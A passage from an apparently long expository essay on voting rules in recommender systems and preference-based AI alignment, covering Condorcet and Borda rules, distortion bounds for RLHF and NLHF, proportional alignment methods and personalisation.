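| MovieLens, model told to choose | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When Du told the models which rule to use, they found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so the differences don't come from mistakes in arithmetic. The models don't each follow a fixed rule either. Repeating an identical prompt changed the selected option in 8 percent of cases for GPT, 10 percent for Qwen and 20 percent for Claude. Two friends who ask the same question twice may therefore get different answers without being told that the method has changed.

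The models sometimes made recommendations even when users kept control of the rule. When both people had the same single favourite, which makes it the Condorcet winner, GPT recommended it every time, Claude in 98.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 82.8 percent. The models differed more when the two people had different favourites but both rules picked the same option. GPT made a recommendation in 1 percent of these cases, Qwen in 20.3 percent and Claude in 65.3 percent. GPT's low rate is defensible, because a third rule might have picked something else.

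A service could avoid the inconsistency by naming a rule in its instructions, since the models can apply one reliably. It could also ask the users, which requires an extra exchange but leaves the decision with the people it affects. Du tested only pairs of people and no majority-based rule, so the audit doesn't show how often these models would pick the Condorcet winner for a larger group.

### Agents for buyers, sellers and fairness goals

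A recommender on a marketplace affects sellers as well as buyers, and its operator may also have fairness goals. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose giving each of these interests its own software agent, often a language model. Each agent ranks the items, and a voting rule combines the rankings. They plan to compare Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and versions of Kemeny's rule. Their main example is tourism, where travellers want suitable trips, hotels want visibility and residents want fewer crowds.

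Much of this design follows earlier work by Aird and colleagues on a peer-to-peer lending platform, where one fairness goal might be to show more loans requested by a particular demographic group. Each goal has an agent that tracks how well recent recommendations have served it. One mechanism decides which agents take part in each recommendation, and another combines their rankings with the user's predicted preferences. Forster, Müllner and colleagues report that this research found very different outcomes under different voting rules.

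In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose matching people with jobs using agents for the candidate, the company and the regulator. In general, they expect Condorcet-based rules to favour matches with majority support and Borda to do more for niche objectives.

Suppose three agents rank five loans. The user's agent ranks loan a first and loan e last, while two fairness agents both rank loan e first and loan a second. Loan e beats every other loan by 2 to 1, so a Condorcet-consistent rule picks the loan that suits the user least. Borda gives loan a 10 points and loan e 8, so it picks loan a, which every agent ranks first or second.

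The usual defence of the Condorcet winner is weak here because the majority for e exists only because the designer created two fairness agents. The vote between a and e would be a tie if the designer merged those two agents into one, or split the user's agent into one for interest and one for risk and both ranked the loans alike. Forster, Müllner and colleagues allow this kind of subdivision, and mention that third parties could have several agents. When designers choose the agents, they should decide openly how much each interest counts and set the weights to match, instead of letting the number of agents determine it.

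Negotiation by language models is an alternative to voting in this setting. Forster, Müllner and colleagues cite a study by Uchoa and colleagues in which a language model that mediated between stakeholders could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to raise overall utility. The study tested only one voting rule, so the result may not hold for voting in general. An advantage of voting is that anyone can recompute the outcome from the rankings, whereas the outcome of a negotiation may depend on which agent writes first or argues most fluently.

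### Do ratings and clicks express preferences?

Condorcet-consistent rules require less of ratings than averaging does, because they need only the order of the ratings to be right. One of Pennock and colleagues' arguments for the weighted average assumes that ratings measure utility. If they do, someone who rates three films 5, 4 and 1 must be indifferent between seeing the middle film for certain and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of the best film and a 25 percent chance of the worst. People giving star ratings are unlikely to have anything like this in mind.

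Sometimes even the order is wrong for the decision being made. Du notes that people on MovieLens rated films for themselves, not for a group. Someone may admire a three-hour documentary and still not want to watch it with friends. The travellers in the study by Emamgholizadeh and colleagues stated their preferences for the task itself, but then discussed the destinations without seeing their earlier answers. Some may have forgotten what they had said, and others may have changed their minds for good reasons. A system that holds members to their first rankings would miss what they learned from each other.

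Clicks are further from preferences because they depend on what the system displays. Suppose 90 percent of users see item x at the top of the screen and 40 percent of those click on it, while 30 percent see item y further down and 60 percent of those click on it. Then 36 percent of all users click on x and 18 percent click on y. In click data like those used by Bayesian Personalized Ranking, the most-clicked item is the Condorcet winner, so x wins even though y got clicks from a larger share of the users who saw it. If the system then keeps x at the top, x will win again in the next round of data.

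The moral argument for Condorcet winners is also weaker when the votes are clicks. It depends on a majority being able to object that they would rather have something else. A majority of clicks shows what attracted attention. People who clicked on an alarming headline did not mean to vote for more such headlines, and many might object to getting them. A system can find out what people would choose by asking them to compare two items directly, as Adaptive Preference Aggregation does, but few users will answer many such questions.

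### Sparse ratings and long catalogues

Most users rate only a tiny part of a catalogue, and this affects majority contests between items more than it affects average ratings. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and each rates 1 percent of the items, chosen at random. Each item then gets about 1,000 ratings, but only about ten users, or one in 10,000, rate both items in a given pair.

People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so real ratings aren't a random sample. If an obscure film has only three ratings, all from fans who prefer it to a famous one, it beats the famous film 3 to 0. Copeland's rule counts this as a full win, the same as a win by thousands of votes. Rules that use margins, such as Ranked Pairs, give a 3-to-0 win little weight.

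In *Privacy Preserving Recommendation System Based on Groups*, Shang, Hui and colleagues (2013) used an approximation of Kemeny's rule to rank items for online interest groups. They added a popularity factor to balance how highly members rated an item against how many had rated it. On data from MovieLens and the review site Epinions, their complete system was more accurate than two established methods of recommending items to individuals. It also differed from those methods in several other ways, so the result can't be credited to Kemeny's rule.

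Their work does show an advantage of majority-based rules for privacy. Each user's device turns ratings into a table of pairwise preferences, and members of a group then randomly swap entries with each other before sending anything to the server. Swapping does not change the group's totals, so the server can calculate every majority margin without receiving any member's own complete table, and a rule that needs only the margins gives the same result as it would without swapping.

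Large catalogues pose a separate difficulty because the number of pairs grows quickly, from about 50 million for 10,000 items to about 500 billion for a million. The ranking may also need updating whenever someone submits new preferences. *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei, 2025) speeds up these updates for footrule aggregation, which approximates Kemeny's rule. For n items, the standard method takes about n^2.5 steps each time a ranking arrives, or 10 billion for 10,000 items. The paper's method takes about n log n steps, or roughly 130,000, regardless of how many rankings came before. It still stores about n² numbers and requires every user to rank every item, which no one does with a large catalogue.

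Their method has a fallback that returns one of the input rankings at random. On average, this produces at most twice the minimum number of disagreements, the same worst-case factor that footrule aggregation guarantees. The fallback is a form of random dictatorship, so a guarantee of this kind is weak evidence that a method respects majorities.

A recommender can avoid most of the computation by applying the voting rule only to a shortlist. For a small group, a computer can count the votes on every pair of a hundred items almost instantly. If the voters are language models, running them is likely to take far longer than counting their votes. Forster, Müllner and colleagues suggest running an agent only when its goal is relevant to the request or has been neglected in recent recommendations. This saves time, but it also changes who votes and may therefore change which item has a majority.

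Shortlisting has a similar side effect. If the Condorcet winner of the whole catalogue reaches the shortlist, it will still beat every other item there. But if the shortlist combines each member's ten favourites and the best compromise ranks eleventh for everyone, the system discards it before the vote, and a Condorcet-consistent rule can't choose it. A designer who wants compromises should build the shortlist from items that every member finds acceptable, as well as from individual favourites.

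## Is the majority's choice the right target?

A system can follow the majority exactly and still serve people badly. Suppose it has to choose between two answers, y and z. For 51 percent of people, y is worth 1 and z is worth 0.9. For the other 49 percent, y is worth 0 and z is worth 1. A majority prefers y, so y is the Condorcet winner, but its average value is 0.51, while the average for z is 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.949.

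### Four ways to judge the case

Majoritarians would choose y. They argue that votes can count equally, whereas nobody can check that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's. A rule that gives more weight to strong preferences also gives people a reason to exaggerate theirs. And if the system chose z, 51 percent could vote to replace it. Losing a vote is easier to accept when majorities shift, because someone who loses on this prompt may win on the next, but this argument fails if the same 49 percent lose every time.

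Utilitarians would choose z, because it gives each member of the majority 0.1 less than y does and each member of the minority 1 more. They can also ask what someone would choose before knowing which group they were in. That person would be sure of at least 0.9 with z, while y would be close to a coin toss between 1 and 0.

Defenders of Borda care about how widely acceptable an answer is. With only two options, Borda's rule also picks y, so they need a third option to make their case. Suppose the 51 percent rank y, z, w and the 49 percent rank z, w, y. Borda's rule now picks z, which gets 149 points for every 100 people, while y gets 102. Nobody ranks z last, and by Maskin's argument, the fact that the minority ranks w between z and y suggests that they strongly prefer z to y.

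Proportionalists object to giving 49 percent of the people nothing. They would have the system answer y about 51 percent of the time and z about 49 percent. The average value is then 0.725, which a utilitarian would consider wasteful because always choosing z would yield more. The proportionalist can reply that setting z's share doesn't require measuring utilities.

### The same rankings, very different stakes

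Rankings alone can't settle the dispute between utilitarians and the others. Suppose three groups of equal size favour a, b and c respectively, and everyone ranks a fourth option, d, second. Then d beats each other option by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner. Borda picks it too.

Suppose each person values their favourite at 1 and the other two extremes at 0, so that a, b and c each average a third. With the same rankings, d could be an excellent compromise, if everyone values it at 0.9, or the worst choice available, if everyone values it at almost nothing.

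Social choice theorists measure this risk by a rule's distortion. They divide the highest possible average utility by the average utility the rule delivers, and take the worst case over all the utilities people might have. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that in the worst case, the rule delivers half of what was possible. In the example, the distortion has no upper limit, because d can be worth as little as we like.

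Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, recall a result from 2006 that generalises this. If people always answer in line with their rankings, Borda and all deterministic Condorcet-consistent rules have infinite distortion. Plurality has the lowest distortion of any deterministic rule, although most social choice theorists think little of it. Gölz et al. take this as a sign that the classical measure is too pessimistic to be a good guide.

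### How hesitation reveals intensity

In their model, people answer with some randomness. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and the sensitivity η is the same for everyone. This is a separate Bradley-Terry model for each person, so the population as a whole needn't follow one.

People with a strong preference nearly always express it, while people who hardly care often choose the answer they like less, so vote shares partly reflect how strongly people feel. If η is 4.6 in the opening example, someone choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99 percent of the time. The 49 percent then nearly always choose z, but the 51 percent see little difference and choose y only 61 percent of the time. As a result, z gets 68 percent of the votes and becomes the Condorcet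 winner. It keeps its majority until η reaches about 39, where the 51 percent choose y about 98 percent of the time.

The same happens to the compromise d when it is worth nothing to anyone. Between a and d, a's supporters nearly always choose a, while the other two groups choose at random, so d loses by about 2 to 1 instead of winning by 2 to 1.

For NLHF, which trains a policy that no rival beats in pairwise comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most

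η / (4σ(η) − 2),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The proof is short. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(u/4 − kv), where k = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people and random responses. Let W be the average utility of the NLHF policy and W* the best achievable average. The NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, so 0 ≤ W/4 − kW*. Rearranging gives W*/W ≤ 1/(4k), which is the bound above.

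The argument requires only that the best policy doesn't beat the chosen one, so it applies to any Condorcet winner of the noisy votes. This gives utilitarians a reason to accept such a winner. If η is 4.6, a Condorcet winner achieves at least 43 percent of the best possible average utility.

Without a penalty for drifting from the base model, standard RLHF chooses the Borda winner. This winner may lose to the best option head to head, so the proof has to compare both with the pool of other responses. The loss can therefore enter twice, and the upper bound on RLHF's distortion is the square of NLHF's. Gölz and colleagues also show that for large η RLHF's distortion is at least about η, so it lies between order η and order η².

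| Sensitivity η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF: worst case | RLHF without a penalty: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

These are worst cases, so they don't show that NLHF would give people better answers on ordinary data.

### Why no rule can do better with the same data

If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a lower distortion than NLHF when there are many options. To see why, suppose 18.7 percent of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81.3 percent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With η at 4.6, the minority's strong preference for a offsets the majority's weak preference against it, so a gets 50 percent against every other option, and the other options also tie with each other. Option a is worth 2.3 times as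 much on average as any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, however many people take part.

Several comparisons from each person could help, because someone who chooses an option over one alternative would also tend to choose it over others. Gölz and colleagues show that a rule can benefit from these extra comparisons only if it sometimes gives more than an equal share of the probability to an option that loses every contest, which Borda and maximal lotteries never do.

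*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers asking the same person about the same kind of choice repeatedly. If they choose one option 73 percent of the time, the model gives the size of the gap between the two options' utilities for that person. In practice, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, so asking again would reveal nothing new.

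Goals other than maximizing the average also require better information. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. With one comparison per person, we can't distinguish an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one, since both produce an even split. According to research that Halpern and colleagues cite, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of opinions if preferences are structured in certain ways. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

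### What the base model does to welfare

When training penalises drifting from the base model, NLHF keeps its guarantee relative to policies that stay at least as close to that model, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

Suppose 96 percent of people value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while 4 percent value b at 1 and the others at 0. With η at 4.6, b wins 4.9 percent of its comparisons with c, and a wins 4.6 percent. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the reward model scores b above a. This ranking would do no harm if the language model could answer c. But if the base model almost never produces c and the penalty keeps it rare, training favours b over a, although a is worth about five times as much on average.

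The example depends on annotators seeing a very different mix of responses from the one the base model produces. When the two mixes are the same, Gölz and colleagues do not prove that the penalty makes RLHF worse. Engineers often draw the responses that annotators compare from the model they are about to train, so the exponential result may have little bearing on their systems.

There is also some reason to doubt the assumption about noise. People differ in how carefully they read, and under the model, someone who makes more slips appears to care less. An easy judgement can also look like a strong preference. Almost everyone can tell which of two answers has a spelling mistake and will reliably choose the other, even if they don't care much about the mistake.

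### If people answer consistently

NLHF's bound grows without limit as η grows. Annotators who think hard about each comparison or follow detailed instructions answer more consistently, so their answers reveal less about how much is at stake.

There is another way to limit the loss. Suppose people and options are points in a shared space, and an option costs each person its distance from them. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, summarise what theorists have proved about this model, where distortion compares total distances and people always choose the nearer option:

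- The best deterministic rules have a distortion of 3.
- Copeland's rule has a distortion of at most 5.
- A maximal lottery has a distortion of at most 3 on average.

Cai and colleagues add that every option a maximal lottery might draw has a distortion below 8.13, so even an unlucky draw can't be arbitrarily bad. They also show that a system can achieve a distortion below 3 by drawing at random from a short published list whose length doesn't depend on the number of voters or options.

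These bounds are possible because the shared space excludes the hard cases. The 51 percent in the opening example like both answers, so they would have to be close to both. If they are at a distance of 0 from y and 0.1 from z, the two answers are at most 0.1 apart, so nobody can be 1 farther from one than from the other. Gölz and colleagues object that real preferences needn't work like this. Someone may like both jazz and opera, but that doesn't mean every jazz lover likes opera.

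### When 51 percent decide every answer

Average utility does not measure how losses are distributed among users. Suppose the same 51 percent of users prefer blunt answers on every prompt. NLHF and RLHF without a penalty will then give only blunt answers, and the other 49 percent will never get the gentle style they want. If two percent of users switch their preference from blunt to gentle, every answer becomes gentle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to both the exclusion of the minority and the sudden switch.

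The proposed "population-proportional alignment" requires that if a share w of people rank an option first, the policy gives it a probability of at least αw. When α is 1, the probabilities match the shares of first choices, which is random dictatorship. Any positive α conflicts with Condorcet consistency, because an option that only a few people rank first must get some probability even when another option beats all the others.

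Pairwise comparisons don't fully determine the first choices. If half the people rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a, every contest is tied and the first choices are a and c. If half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b, every contest is still tied, but the first choices are b and c.

Kim and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit on each option's share of first choices. That share can't exceed the option's vote share in any contest, since everyone who ranks it first votes for it every time. Their method finds each option's lowest vote share, u, and makes the option's probability proportional to u. In the five-person colour profile, u is 40 percent for red, 60 percent for blue and 0 for green, which are exactly the shares of first choices. In the nine-voter profile, the method gives 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, which also match the shares of first choices exactly. In the tied populations, it gives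 each option a third, including the one that nobody ranks first.

The method limits what a group can gain by lying. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, so 40 percent of the people can't make their favourite the answer more than 70 percent of the time.

A designer can also move gradually towards majority rule by making the probabilities proportional to u × e^(su). With s at 0 the method is unchanged, and as s grows it approaches minimax, which is Condorcet-consistent. In the colour profile, setting s to 10 raises blue's probability from 60 percent to 92 percent.

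Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows results for s = 0. A proportionality level of 1 means that each group's favourite gets at least the group's share, and a level of 0 means that some group's favourite gets nothing.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|---|
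| Films | Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Films | NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Favourite colours, language model | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Favourite colours, language model | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Writing style, language model | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| Writing style, language model | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The film test measured the win rate against randomly chosen films, a measure equivalent to a Borda score, so RLHF was bound to come first. In the colour test, the proportional method still gave the worst-served group less than a tenth of its due share. The style test looks more encouraging, because the gain in proportionality lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. However, another language model, GPT-4.1, stood in for the annotators and also classified the answers.

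Counting only first choices is a serious limitation. A fully proportional policy would never choose d, the excellent compromise in the example, because it is nobody's favourite. Proportionality is also a poor goal where one answer is wrong. If 5 percent of annotators believe a false medical claim, few people would want 5 percent of answers to repeat it.

### Matching groups

Xiao and colleagues argue for a similar goal. If three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, they think the model should give the first answer 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, because always giving the first ignores the minority. Their basic axiom, preference matching, requires the model to choose its answers with a particular set of probabilities whenever that set alone can reproduce every pairwise vote share.

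Reward modelling satisfies this axiom if engineers turn the scores directly into probabilities, but policy optimisation can then violate it. At β = 10, with a base model that gives both answers equally often, an answer preferred by 60 percent of people makes up 98 percent of the output.

For other profiles, Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching. The designer divides the people into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley-Terry model, finds the matching probabilities for each group, and averages them, weighted by group size. They prove that standard reward modelling does not achieve group preference matching on some profiles.

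Xiao and colleagues also state that the result doesn't depend on how the designer divides the people, but a small example seems to contradict this. Suppose one person ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. As a single group, they are evenly split on every pair, so each option gets a third. As two groups of one, a and c get half each and b gets nothing. The practical version avoids the ambiguity by using each option's share of first-place rankings, which makes it random dictatorship again. They present it as a proposal for future work.

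Reward ensembles keep more of each ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe pairwise calibration, a method that four of them developed in 2025. Engineers train a small set of reward models and weight them so that their combined votes match the public's vote share on every pair. Two models are enough for the colour profile. One, with a weight of 40 percent, ranks red, green, blue, and the other, with 60 percent, ranks blue, red, green. Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle needs three models. Each model is consistent, so the ensemble can represent the disagreement without any single score having to do so.

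The method doesn't require anyone to sort people into demographic groups. But matching the vote shares doesn't guarantee that the models resemble real people. In the tied populations above, an ensemble split between the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a would match the votes exactly even if the real people were split between b, a, c and c, a, b. The designer must also still choose whether to sample from the models, show several answers or combine them.

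### A fixed score that shares out the ranking

Some systems need a single scoring formula to use repeatedly, for example to decide which charity gets each food donation. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether a single weighted sum of features can treat groups proportionally. By their standard, a group that makes up a share w of the population should agree with the system's ranking on at least a share w of all pairs.

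The obvious method is to average everyone's weights. Suppose 60 percent of people want longer answers and 40 percent want shorter ones, and the two groups put equal and opposite weights on length. The average still favours length, but more weakly, so the resulting ranking is the majority's, and the minority disagrees with the order of every pair.

Baharav and colleagues instead treat each person's weights as a direction and choose the angular mean, the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. If differences between items are equally likely to point in every direction, the share of pairs on which two people disagree is the angle between their directions divided by 180 degrees. In the example, the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority and 108 from the minority, so the majority agrees with it on 60 percent of pairs and the minority on 40 percent. Baharav and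 colleagues prove that under this assumption, every group gets at least its share in the long run.

Oddly, the formula in this example has to put most of its weight on something other than length, such as formality, even if neither group cares about formality. The weights would be about 0.31 on length and 0.95 on formality. Ranking by a feature nobody cares about works like shuffling, so each side gets its share by chance.

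The standard is also easy to meet for small groups. A random ranking agrees with each person on half of all pairs on average, which is more than the standard requires for any minority.

Baharav and colleagues tested five rules on the preferences of 137 people about dilemmas for self-driving cars, 404 people about kidney allocation and 19 people about food donations. On the full data, people mostly agreed and the choice of rule made little difference. To create more disagreement, they kept only two features from each dataset. In the reduced kidney data, each person was entitled to agreement on 1/404 of the pairs. The worst-served person got 0.3 times that from ordinary averaging and 3.3 times from the angular mean, which is still agreement on less than 1 percent of the pairs.

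Proportional Sequential Borda raised this to about 19 percent. The rule fills one place at a time and reduces the weight of people whose preferences it has already served. The gain comes from adjusting to each list of items instead of applying a fixed formula. No fixed formula can guarantee proportionality within every short list, although the gap shrinks as lists get longer.

### When to avoid a common answer

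If a blunt answer affects only the person who reads it, a vote may be unnecessary. In the opening example, a system that knew each user's group could give y to the 51 percent and z to the 49 percent, and everyone would get an answer worth 1. This is much better than always answering y, but only slightly better than always answering z, which already averages 0.949. The gain is larger when no compromise exists. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equal groups that each value a different response at 1 and the other's at 0. Any common policy averages ½, while giving each group its favourite raises the average to 1.

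Users usually belong to several groups, such as an age group and an occupation. Brodkey and colleagues train a policy that keeps a separate distribution for each group and, for each user, mixes the distributions of that user's groups. Each new comparison updates all of that user's groups. They prove that every group gets NLHF's distortion guarantee relative to the best common policy for that group. If the members of a group share a favourite, and the policy can move far enough from the base model to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

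They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. NLHF raised the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off than random choice did. The researchers chose the groups by judgement, partly after looking at a sample of the ratings, so other groups might show a smaller difference.

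Personalisation requires the system to know or guess which groups a user belongs to, and users may not want to tell it. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. And a user's preference isn't enough to decide how the system should respond when the response affects someone else, as when a user asks for help writing an insulting message. The public still has to agree on which requests the system should refuse and how far it should adapt to each user.

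Showing several answers avoids some of these problems, because users see views they didn't ask for and choose for themselves. This works well for a question about a disputed policy but less well for an agent that has to book one hotel, and users may tire of reading five replies to a simple question. If there are more views than the system can show, the designer again needs a rule for choosing among them, and a majority could fill every slot with versions of its own favourite.

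Explicit rights protect people by removing some questions from the vote. For example, a designer could require that no majority of annotators can make a model reveal private information. This protects a small minority better than proportionality, which would still allow the harmful answer some of the time. But someone has to write the list of rights, and annotators have no special authority to do it.

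Rights can also conflict with unanimous preferences, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Suppose a service can show a violent film to Dana, to Eli or to nobody. Dana would prefer that nobody see it, but would rather watch it herself than have Eli watch it. Eli would most like Dana to see it, and would rather watch it himself than have nobody see it. If each has the right to decide whether to watch, showing it to nobody must rank above showing it to Dana, and showing it to Eli must rank above showing it to nobody. But both prefer showing it to Dana over showing it to Eli, so a designer can't respect both people's rights and PO. Most people would side with the rights, because the unanimous preference comes from each person's wish to control what the other watches.
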